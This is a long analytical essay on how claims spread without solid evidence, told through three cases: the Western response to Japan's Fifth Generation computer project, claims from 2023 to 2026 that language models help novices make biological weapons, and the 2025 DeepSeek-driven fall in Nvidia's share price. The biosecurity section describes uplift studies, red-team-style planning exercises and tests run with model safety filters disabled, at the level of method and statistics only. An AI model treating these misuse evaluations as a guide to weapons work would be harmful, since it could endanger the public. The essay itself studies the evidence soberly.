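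Cooper and Kahn visited Japan and, according to Roland and Shiman, came back thinking that the Japanese were far behind the United States in AI and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper nevertheless used Japan as an argument in private talks with members of Congress, "unabashedly", as he later put it. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told the historians, and he said he had made the trip specifically to gather material for that argument.

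The head of a defence agency who had inspected the Japanese project asked for money even though what he had learned privately was reassuring. He would have asked whatever he had found, so outsiders could infer nothing about Japan from his request. An outsider in 1983 might well have assumed, however, that he knew something worrying.

Cooper gave this account in 1994, after the Japanese project had ended in disappointment, and hindsight may have made him remember more scepticism than he had felt. The changes between drafts written at the time give his account some support. His boss Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, however, seems to have been worried about Japan. Paul Losleben, a DARPA programme manager, later said that without the Fifth Generation project Strategic Computing "would never have happened". He and Cooper could both be right, because Cooper may have needed the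 argument about Japan to win votes without believing it himself.

Congress approved the programme, and President Reagan signed the appropriation in December 1983.

### Four answers, and how independent they were

By 1984 the United States, Britain and the European Community had committed money, and American companies had formed a research consortium.

| Programme | Money | Reason its backers gave |
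|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing (US, 1983–1993) | About $1 billion on top of DARPA's existing computing budget | Japan, the Soviet Union or military needs, depending on the draft and the audience |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, MCC (US companies, from 1983) | $300 million in its first eight years, from member companies | Japanese competition in chips and computers |
| Alvey (Britain, 1984–1990) | £350 million, of which £200 million came from the state | The Fifth Generation project |
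| ESPRIT (European Community, first phase 1984–1988) | 1.5 billion European currency units, half from the Community | Keeping European industry competitive with the United States and Japan |

The four responses were partly connected, so they were not four separate judgements that the Japanese threat was real. When Michael Dertouzos, the director of MIT's computer science laboratory, learned of the Japanese plan, he "got on the horn and started screaming," as he put it. He wrote to the presidents of computer companies, and partly in response William Norris, the chairman of Control Data Corporation, called the meeting that led to MCC. Dertouzos also visited the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, and worked with Cooper and Kahn, so his warning reached people behind both the industry consortium and the government programme.

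A British Department of Industry mission of academics, civil servants and business people went to Japan in October 1981 and attended the conference on the project. There was nothing to test yet, so they could only have seen a plan and the people who meant to carry it out. Britain also had a reason to respond that had little to do with AI. Its main computer maker, ICL, was in difficulty and negotiating with Japan's Fujitsu to secure its survival.

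People who warned about Japan's project also used governments' spending as evidence. Kahn's 1982 draft treated the size of Japan's planned budget as a measure of the danger, although a budget shows only how much a ministry wants something. *The Fifth Generation* had helped to create the alarm, and a revised edition endorsed the official reaction, singling out Strategic Computing as a particularly appropriate response to Japan. Some computer scientists observed at the time that Japan's success with cars and chips made its computing plans credible, and that this credibility gave legitimacy to much related research in the West.

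Most officials argued that their country could not risk being the only one without a programme. Sociologists of expectations describe this pressure. Direct claims that one government's response proved the Japanese machines would work are harder to find.

### The sceptics, and what they were sceptical of

Critics were most useful when they assessed the two layers of the Japanese plan separately. An American researcher in common-sense reasoning visited ICOT and reviewed Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book in 1983. He considered the parallel logic machines a straightforward engineering task that would almost certainly succeed. He doubted that the larger goal, intelligent processing of knowledge, could be met in ten years, because some of it needed fundamental discoveries, which cannot be scheduled. In August 1982 he had already written that AI was not ready for a Manhattan Project because the equivalent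 of nuclear fission had not yet been discovered, though he added that the Japanese project might still produce worthwhile results.

Others doubted the American response. Cooper and DeLauer asked the Defense Science Board to study military uses of the new computers, and its report of December 1984 endorsed DARPA's chosen applications. Two members dissented. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, thought the plan favoured the glamorous and speculative over the feasible, and feared it would waste a generation of young scientists. Robert Everett, the president of the Mitre Corporation, thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than faster computers. Both were judging whether the promised machines could be built and used, and the size of a rival's budget was not evidence of that.

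Jack Schwartz, a mathematician at New York University, was blunter, and in 1987 called the Fifth Generation "a foolish project misconceived from the beginning". His verdict fits the upper layer fairly well but was too sweeping for the whole plan, because parallel hardware had a future. Many people in the computer business also doubted that it did, and Strategic Computing helped to prove them wrong.

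### What the money bought

By the time ICOT's main programme ended in 1992, it had built parallel machines and KL1, a logic programming language to run on them. The project's organisers said that it had reached its objectives "to a certain extent", and they spent one more year on evaluation and improvement before closing it in March 1993. The work had a lasting influence on concurrent logic programming, a form of logic programming in which many processes run at once. The project failed commercially. It did not produce the promised machines that could reason and converse, and the computer industry went on building ordinary processors.

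The American programme had similar results. Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, though it had some remarkable technical successes. Its managers helped to develop working massively parallel computers, which divide a calculation among hundreds or thousands of processors. One built by Intel set a speed record of 8.6 billion arithmetic operations a second in May 1991. By the autumn of 1989 the speech recognition system Sphinx could handle a thousand-word vocabulary with 94% accuracy for speakers it had not been trained on, but Kahn's draft of May 1983 had aimed for 10,000 words in an office. The programme did worst with expert systems, where programs built for one task found buyers but general-purpose ones that would suit any military use did not appear.

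The defence of the programmes that answered Japan's is that they paid for good work regardless of what Japan was doing. Peter Denning, a former president of the Association for Computing Machinery, thought that DARPA wanted to rebuild academic computing and played on fears of foreign competition to sell the research. A participant at a 1985 conference said more bluntly, "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money."

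This defence has considerable merit. Official attention did change the technology, through the resource loop. But the money mostly improved a different capability from the one in the warning. Parallel computers became much faster while general reasoning lagged, so the successes do not show that the 1981 forecast was right. Nor do they show that the spending was well chosen, because nobody knows what the same researchers would have done with ordinary grants. The American reviewer thought that the hope of quick applications was already luring too many students away from basic research, a harm that would not appear in any programme's accounts.

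### The fall in funding

Funding began to shrink in the second half of the 1980s. In 1985 Congress passed a deficit-reduction law that ended Reagan's defence build-up and disrupted Strategic Computing. In November 1987 Schwartz took charge of the DARPA office responsible for the programme. By 1990 the work on faster machines had in effect moved to a separate programme for high-performance computing, leaving Strategic Computing mainly with AI and its applications.

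Congress would have cut the defence budget whether or not expert systems worked, so taking the deficit cuts as proof that AI had failed would have repeated the mistake of 1983 in the other direction. DARPA's choice of which work to keep expanding was better evidence, because its managers could see the results. The AI projects were still struggling to meet the goals of 1983, while the parallel machines had far exceeded expectations.

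### What an observer could have checked in 1983

Someone without access to DARPA's private opinions could still have learned a good deal, first by asking who at ICOT was working on the hard part. The American reviewer had asked who was working on common sense, without which a machine can hardly reason about everyday matters, and was told that nobody was. ICOT's staff were also company engineers on three-year loans, an arrangement better suited to building machines than to open-ended research.

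An observer could also have measured the distance to the goal from DARPA's plan of October 1983, which DARPA approved for public release. The robot vehicle was to cross 50 kilometres of open country on a reconnaissance mission, using an expert system of about 6,500 rules that applied 7,000 rules a second. Expert systems of the day had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Faster hardware might close this 70- to 140-fold gap in speed within a decade, but no existing system gave grounds for judging whether 6,500 rules would be enough to drive across country.

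Reporters could trace the warnings to their sources, because congressional hearings were public and computer scientists knew that Feigenbaum depended on DARPA money. A reporter who asked each alarmed official what he had seen would have heard about the Tokyo conference, Feigenbaum's book, and Japanese cars and memory chips. These were good reasons to watch the project, but none of them was a test of a reasoning machine.

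## Claims that language models help make biological weapons, 2023–2026

Unlike Japan's reasoning machines in 1983, the chatbots of 2023 existed and could be tested. Researchers could have measured uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it, by comparing a group given a chatbot and the internet with a group given only the internet. No public study did this for biological weapons until January 2024. By then, senators from both parties had expressed alarm about the danger, and President Biden had signed an executive order that told companies to test for it.

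The claim was that large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could help people without specialist training make a biological weapon. Most of what the public heard about it in 2023 came from very few sources.

### The sources of 2023

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice et al., June 2023) described a course exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave advice on one stage after another. Soice and colleagues concluded that LLMs will make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as somebody credibly identifies them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

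The exercise had no comparison group of students using a search engine. The chatbots would have given the same answers whether they added a great deal to what a search engine offers or nothing, so the exercise gives almost no evidence for or against uplift. It did show that the chatbots of early 2023 would discuss the subject, which was a good reason to improve their safeguards and run a proper comparison.

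A month later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a more careful version of the claim to a Senate subcommittee. According to *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI models could supply the specialist knowledge that would-be attackers cannot find in textbooks or on Google. They found that existing models could fill in some of the missing steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI systems could fill in all of them if developers and governments did not put guardrails in place.

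Anthropic did not publish the data. Amodei offered senators a private briefing and said that Anthropic had already briefed government officials and researchers, all of whom had found the results disquieting. The people briefed had seen evidence that the public had not, but outsiders could not tell whether weaker results would have reassured the people briefed.

Amodei's position could both hurt and help Anthropic commercially. He asked for compulsory safety tests that Anthropic would also have to pass, and accepted that they might slow the whole industry. But a forecast that AI would soon transform science, for better and worse, was also attractive to investors.

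Amodei's qualifications soon dropped out of accounts of his testimony. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported it as a warning that AI could help otherwise unskilled people develop biological weapons. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* changed two to three years to "as little as two years". The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes the extrapolation from the hearing without the condition about guardrails, so Amodei himself may have left out that condition when he spoke. None of these accounts was fabricated, but someone who read only the news would have come away with a shorter deadline and no idea that the 2023 models had done the job badly.

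In October 2023, RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, an interim report by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. They found that LLMs could produce worrying text, but left it to future research to determine whether that text would help an attacker.

### Who cited whom

These sources soon began to refer to one another. Amodei mentioned in his testimony that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had raised similar concerns before the Senate in March. RAND's final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), listed Amodei's testimony and the classroom exercise among the concerns it set out to examine. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) also mentioned the classroom exercise, and suggested how LLMs might have helped past terrorist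 groups that failed. The paper reports no experiment, and Sandbrink called it an open question whether LLMs at the time taught such subjects better than a search engine.

The blogger 1a3orn read every source on biological risk cited in "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models", a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and wrote about them in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a post on the online forum LessWrong. The paper argued that some future models would be too dangerous for their developers to release for anyone to download and modify. Some of the sources were background on AI in chemistry, and others were statements from OpenAI and Anthropic, including a newspaper article about Amodei's testimony. The scientific sources were the classroom exercise and Sandbrink's paper. The policy paper also cited a statement by Helena Biosecurity, which cited the classroom exercise as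 well.

The chain therefore contained two pieces of evidence, Anthropic's unpublished study and an exercise without a control group. Sources later in the chain also worded the claim more firmly. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, cited the exercise as evidence that AI systems *will* increase the number of people able to commit bioterrorism.

1a3orn asked of each source whether an LLM provides information that people could not easily get elsewhere, and whether a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. The second question matters because other obstacles may be much larger. 1a3orn compared this to atomic physics, which is much easier to learn than refined uranium is to get, so nobody tries to prevent nuclear weapons by censoring textbooks. Apart from Anthropic's private data, 1a3orn found nothing in the chain that could have shown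 that such models were safe. These sources would have looked much the same if the claim had been false, which by Bayes' rule makes them weak evidence for it.

The post also noted that the charity Open Philanthropy had funded many of the organisations in the chain, and suggested that it might have paid for the conclusion it wanted. This accusation is weaker than the rest. Replying to *Propaganda or Science*, a researcher at another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy wrote that the charity had hardly ever asked for particular work. The charity had also funded the employer of a researcher whose paper, which 1a3orn cited with approval, argued that knowledge was not the main obstacle. A funder can shape a field by choosing whom to fund, without ordering any results, but so can a sceptical funder.

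Other replies corrected the post. The policy paper had stated in a footnote that it did not consider existing models too risky, and 1a3orn conceded that the post should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models. 1a3orn had also justified choosing the paper by saying that many policy experts had praised it, but one commenter pointed out that all four of those experts were co-authors. The post had exposed a chain of dependent sources, yet it treated these four as independent. A co-author added that their comments had not called the paper good or thoughtful, but accepted the criticism of its biological sources.

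The hardest reply to answer came from an employee of SecureBio, where two of the people behind the classroom exercise worked. The employee agreed that the published papers did not show that current LLMs increased the risk, but said that people in biosecurity often have evidence they consider too dangerous to share, so outsiders see only part of what convinced them. If so, a thin public record is weaker evidence against the claim than it would be in most fields. The employee also admitted that this secrecy means nobody can correct an expert who has misread a secret example. 1a3orn answered that an organisation that wants new laws based on secret information should invite trusted opponents to check its reasoning, and pay them for their time. That seems right, because it is hard to see how outsiders could otherwise tell whether the secret evidence is sound.

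### From citation to executive order, and back

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. According to Mouton and colleagues, it required companies with the most advanced AI tools to run tests to ensure that nobody could use the tools to produce biological or nuclear weapons. The companies had to report the results to the government but did not have to publish them. On 1 November, governments at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, signed a declaration that named biotechnology among the fields that worried them most.

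Neither document cites research on the question, so we can't tell from them how much the sources of 2023 mattered. A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the perceived risk was possibly a significant reason for the British and American moves on AI policy. That is a reasonable guess, but governments had many other reasons to act on AI that autumn.

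The effect of reactions on later claims is easier to document. When OpenAI introduced its own study of the danger in January 2024, it wrote that researchers and policymakers had highlighted the concern, citing a 2023 White House publication first and then Sandbrink. The citation was accurate, since the White House was worried, but anyone who skims the references will see a government document next to scientific papers, where it looks like one more source for the claim. Neither the executive order nor President Trump's revocation of it in January 2025 was evidence about the models.

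### Two tests in January 2024

Unlike the classroom exercise, the study in RAND's final report had a control group. Mouton and colleagues recruited teams of three to play malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two LLMs. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts then rated each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9.

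Plans from teams with an LLM scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and no plan came close to being workable. However, only four teams worked without an LLM, and the members' backgrounds seem to have mattered more than the tools. One of the models also refused many requests, so the study tested its safeguards as well as its knowledge. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the LLMs of summer 2023, but said they had not measured how far beyond.

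In its announcement, RAND concluded that LLMs do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called this a possible overstatement, because the study had looked only at planning. So the reassuring result was reported without its qualifications, as the alarming one had been. DailyAI, a news site, did quote Christopher Mouton as saying that future models might close the gap. Someone who had helped to spread the earlier claims posted the new finding on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, because it seemed important to give a negative result the same attention.

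OpenAI published its study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a few days after RAND's. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, gave them all internet access, and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants answered written questions on five stages of making a biological threat, and experts who did not know who had used the model scored the answers out of 10. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. With 100 participants, the study could have detected only very large effects.

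OpenAI summed up its results on GPT-4 as "at most a mild uplift". DailyAI ran the story as *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024), while DeepLearning.AI titled its account *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search*. The study was inconclusive because the small difference it found might not have been real. DailyAI's headline treated that difference as a danger, and DeepLearning.AI's treated it as zero.

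### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

By 2025 the leading AI companies had written rules that tied safeguards to their models' abilities. Anthropic's rules require safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. These include filters against dangerous requests about weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic applied them to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The company said it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

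OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. Under its rules, OpenAI labels a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do so, but treated it as High anyway. It did the same with the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August.

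These are precautionary classifications. Like the emergency measures in the waterworks case, the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, so the decision to adopt them is weak evidence of what the company believes. However, Anthropic's tests had given a clear answer for its earlier models, and the same kind of test no longer did. The model had therefore probably improved at the tested tasks, but this falls far short of showing that a novice could make a weapon with it.

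Labels for AI risk levels make it easy to miss that a model's dangerous capabilities have not been confirmed. "Claude Opus 4 has reached ASL-3" is correct if it means that Anthropic has activated the ASL-3 safeguards, but a reader who knows that the level exists for models that help people make weapons will think this model does. OpenAI's "High" names a degree of capability, so only the words "treat as" indicate that nobody has measured it. Amodei's caveat about guardrails and RAND's restriction of its findings to planning were longer and plainer than those two words, but they were still lost.

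A company that classifies one model this way will normally give its more capable successors the same label until somebody finds a way to rule the danger out. Two companies have built up lists of models at the dangerous level over a few releases. Every entry on such a list may reflect the same unanswered question rather than a new finding.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

The most direct public test began five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks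 that together imitate the work of building a virus. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using LLMs, but no instruction in biology. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 novices with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, the study's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Biology experts and skilled forecasters surveyed by Hong and colleagues had expected much higher rates, 27% for the LLM group and 12% for the others.

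The trial had nine successes in all, too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if LLMs doubled the odds of success. Suppose a reader initially thought it equally likely that LLMs doubled the odds or did nothing, and then learned only that the difference was not statistically significant. That result has a probability of 64% if LLMs double the odds and about 95% if they do nothing, a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.67, so the reader's belief in a doubling should fall from 50% to about 40%. If the reader were instead considering a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, that belief should fall from 50% to about 22%.

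After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The estimated probability that LLMs helped is about 85%. For the three central tasks, the interval runs from 0.69 to 2.35, which just includes the ratio of 2.25 that the forecasters had expected. The forecasters were badly wrong about how many people would succeed, but the trial does not quite rule out their estimate of the uplift.

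Other results suggested a modest benefit. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that staff recorded. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in that task was statistically significant. These patterns deserve some weight, though a study with many measures will usually produce a few favourable results.

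Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with LLMs came to think the models were helping them less, while people without access, who could not check, became more convinced that the models would have helped them. This is a small survey result.

The trial doesn't show that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to take precautions. They had written that they could not rule out a serious effect, and the trial's interval, which reaches 2.62, does not rule one out either. But the trial is evidence against reading their classifications as findings of such an effect. It took place at the start of the period covered by Amodei's forecast of two to three years, which ran from July 2025 to July 2026. The models of that summer were still far from filling in all the missing pieces for a novice.

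The paper lists several reasons not to generalize from its result. The models date from the middle of 2025, and newer ones make fewer errors in biology. People will also get better at using them. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder, and they were students with a few hours of practice, while a determined attacker might have months. The study's funding came partly from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies that would have to pay for stricter rules, and partly from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. Each had one representative on the advisory board, and neither had authority over the study's design.

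*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based work also from February, had a very different result. It reports that access to LLMs raised novices' scores substantially, often to the level of experts or above, and that the models' safeguards hardly got in the way. The two results are compatible because a novice who gets the right answer to a written question from a model can still fail at the laboratory bench, where much of the skill is manual. Reports about AI and biology that quote only one of the studies will mislead readers. The computer study also calls on governments and developers either to demonstrate that their models do not make dangerous biology easier or to strengthen the safeguards considerably. Every inconclusive study would then lead to stricter safeguards, which is defensible provided that nobody later cites the safeguards as the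 missing demonstration.

### Plans that do not depend on the claim

RAND has published opposing conclusions about whether language models help people make biological weapons. In 2024, Mouton and colleagues compared teams with and without a model and found no significant effect. A year later, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users to develop such weapons. They examined newer models, which could explain the difference, but they relied on examples of what models can tell a user instead of comparing teams. Citing RAND as evidence in this debate is therefore useful only if the citation specifies which study and which models.

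Official attention has meanwhile moved to preparation. RAND and Helena, the think tank whose biosecurity statement appeared in 1a3orn's chain, held a workshop on the subject. Its proceedings, *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026), are for readers who want to turn "the growing concern" into practical steps. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND report of August 2026 proposes nine measures, among them tightening control of biological tools and datasets, making the materials for a weapon harder to buy, and improving public health preparedness as a deterrent.

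The case for some of these measures depends much more on the size of the uplift than the case for others does. Preparedness for outbreaks would save lives in a natural epidemic, and controls on materials would hinder an attacker who had learned everything from textbooks, so someone who thinks LLMs add nothing could support both. Restrictions on biological data would slow medical research, and the argument for them is much stronger if AI increases the number of people who could use the data to do harm. It also matters who those people are. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that he expects people will soon send their questions to AI agents that operate specialised biology software for them. The laboratory trial did not test that combination or anyone who already had laboratory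 skills.

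## DeepSeek and the fall in Nvidia's share price, January 2025

On Monday 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company in Wall Street's history. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, which said it had trained a model close to the best American ones for less than $6 million. A market fall might deserve more weight as evidence than a hearing or an executive order, because investors lose money if they sell a good share too cheaply, while the officials who responded to warnings about biological weapons did not stand to lose money if the warnings were wrong.

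### Two timelines

In late December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, along with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which contains the cost figure. On 20 January 2025, it released R1, a model built on V3 that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Both models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model independently.

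| Date | Evidence about the models | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | V3, its test scores and its training cost | No sell-off |
| 20 January 2025 | R1, its test scores and its prices | Machine-learning specialists take notice |
| 22 January | | AI shares rise on a plan for $500 billion of American AI infrastructure |
| 24–26 January | Several days of public use; essays that reinterpret the published figures | Investors circulate an essay arguing against Nvidia's shares |
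| 27 January | | DeepSeek's app leads Apple's US download chart; Nvidia falls 17%; the president and the Senate's Democratic leader comment |

The sell-off came a week after DeepSeek released R1 and more than a month after it released V3 (Axios, *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock*, 2025). Fortune had already written about DeepSeek the week before (Nusca, 2025).

Investors gained some real evidence about the model in the week after 20 January. At the start they had only DeepSeek's own test scores for R1, but a week later many people had tried it. The app's popularity was weaker evidence, because the app was free and new. Neither people's experience with R1 nor the app's popularity could show what the model had cost to train, and the sell-off was mainly about cost.

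Jeffrey Emanuel, a blogger in Brooklyn, published a 12,000-word essay on 24 January and saw 35 readers the next day, according to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, which summarises a MarketWatch story. Then the investors Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant shared it with their 1.8 million and 2.6 million followers. This looks like a cascade, but a more charitable reading is that the essay informed investors. Few fund managers read technical reports, so they can learn something new from an essay that works out what a report implies for chip sales, even if every fact in it is old. Emanuel also argued that Nvidia's own customers were building rival chips, so a reader could have sold after finishing the essay without having any opinion about R1.

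### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a reduced version of the H100 that Nvidia made for sale to China under US export rules. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that the estimate covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and trial experiments. Because the estimate is based on rent, it also leaves out the cost of buying the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used.

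R1 needed further training on top of V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this took 512 chips running for about 198 hours and then about 80 more, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. The total is roughly 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. Adding this to the cost of training V3 gives $5.87 million, so "under $6 million" also holds for R1, with the same omissions.

The figure is plausible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that a model of V3's size should need 2.5 million chip-hours. But the figure does leave things out, a problem not unique to DeepSeek. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a much smaller open model, says that a single dollar figure misses much of the work. Choosing one setting for that model meant running four versions of a training stage, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. DeepSeek's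 figure may also omit a cost borne by OpenAI, which suggested on 29 January that DeepSeek might have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

People retold the figure as several ratios that measure different things. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips, 11 times as many as V3. R1 cost customers about 1/27th as much as OpenAI's o1-preview, but a company can set a low price for reasons other than low costs. Emanuel's essay, as quoted by The Felder Report, put DeepSeek's computing cost at 1/45th for comparable performance and suggested that the whole industry had bought far too much computing power.

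That last step compares two different kinds of spending. O'Brien (2025), in *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/27/2025*, wrote that the low cost, "if true", called into question the huge sums American companies planned to spend. But those plans were largely for data centres, which are also used for research and for answering customers' questions, while DeepSeek's figure was for one training run. The elevenfold saving in chip-hours, though impressive, is weak evidence of how many chips the world would need once cheaper models had more users.

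### The fall becomes an argument

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment" on Sunday 26 January, the day before Nvidia's record loss. He was reacting to the model, although he had investments in the industry and an interest in the government's response. By Monday the phrase had reached the Senate. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, spoke that day of "Today's announcement from China", according to the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), although R1 had been released a week earlier. On Tuesday he said that the country had faced an inflection point "yesterday", according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, which dated the technical event to the day of the market's reaction.

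President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry on the same Monday, and Meyer (2025) reported this in the same sentence as the loss of over $1 trillion in US share values. Trump also said that cheaper AI could be a good thing. Others treated the fall itself as evidence. MoneyWeek's *China's DeepSeek AI is a 'Sputnik moment' for the US* began with the trillion-dollar loss, then said that DeepSeek had upended illusions of American leadership. More than a year later, *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cited Nvidia's loss and declared that it was no longer valid to assume advanced AI needs massive, US-controlled computing power. It said this had changed "within a single news cycle", which is too short a time for anyone to audit a training run.

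Governments also restricted DeepSeek. Australia banned its products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar rule in July. These bans are not evidence that R1 was good, because the concerns behind them, which were privacy, security and the reach of Chinese law, would apply equally to a mediocre chatbot. The same is true of most of the findings that the House Select Committee on China announced in April in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), such as the charges that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party and manipulated information to suit the party. But the committee would hardly have taken an interest in an app that nobody downloaded, so its attention does reflect DeepSeek's popularity.

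Opponents and supporters of chip export controls both drew on the episode. The Daily Beast's report on the market rout included the claim that American sanctions had led Chinese researchers to develop models that need far less computing power. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) lists Nvidia's fall and, directly after it, the suggestion that US policy to slow China may have encouraged innovation there. The House committee, by contrast, wanted wider controls and better enforcement, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. Schumer, who had put great emphasis on 27 January, later attacked Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chips to China.

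Nvidia's shares would have fallen whether the export controls had forced DeepSeek to economise or DeepSeek had succeeded in spite of them, so the fall is almost no evidence for either explanation. Evidence about DeepSeek's access to chips is more useful. Its chief executive had said before the episode that money was not his problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had an obvious interest in seeing the bans lifted, but his remark is at least relevant to the dispute. In a later letter, the House Select Committee on China cited Nvidia's own records to argue that support from Nvidia let DeepSeek improve R1 dramatically. If that is right, R1 is weaker evidence of what Chinese engineers could do without American help than either side supposed.

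### What a share price can measure

Shares in companies that supply AI with chips and power fell far more than shares in companies that buy chips or compete with DeepSeek for users. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, reported that Vertiv, which equips data centres, fell 29.9% and the electricity company Vistra fell 28.3%. Microsoft fell only 2.1% and Alphabet, Google's parent, 4.2%. Meta, whose open models competed directly with DeepSeek's, rose 1.9%, and Apple rose 3.3%. This pattern fits a drop in the demand investors expected for chips, not a general judgement that American AI had fallen behind.

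The size of the fall is weaker evidence than it seems of how firmly investors believed the story. One common formula values a company by dividing next year's expected cash by the difference between the return investors require and the growth they expect. If they require 10% and expect growth of 7%, the difference is 3 percentage points. Lowering expected growth to 6.4% widens the difference to 3.6 points and reduces the value by 17%. The value would fall by the same amount if investors decided there was a one-in-three chance that Nvidia was worth half as much as they had thought. They could therefore have caused the record loss while believing that Nvidia would probably be fine. By Tuesday afternoon, according to Fortune (2025), the shares had regained more than 6%, although R1 had not changed.

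The argument for trusting the price anyway is that it pools what many people know. Some traders had presumably run R1 themselves, and anyone who held Nvidia shares had reason to hope that the cheap-AI story was wrong, so their selling suggests that they believed it despite their interests. There is also evidence that investors can distinguish between releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that in the three days around each of 29 releases by leading developers, the shares most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed by about 1.1 percentage points on average, compared with about 0.3 points for 36 releases by other developers.

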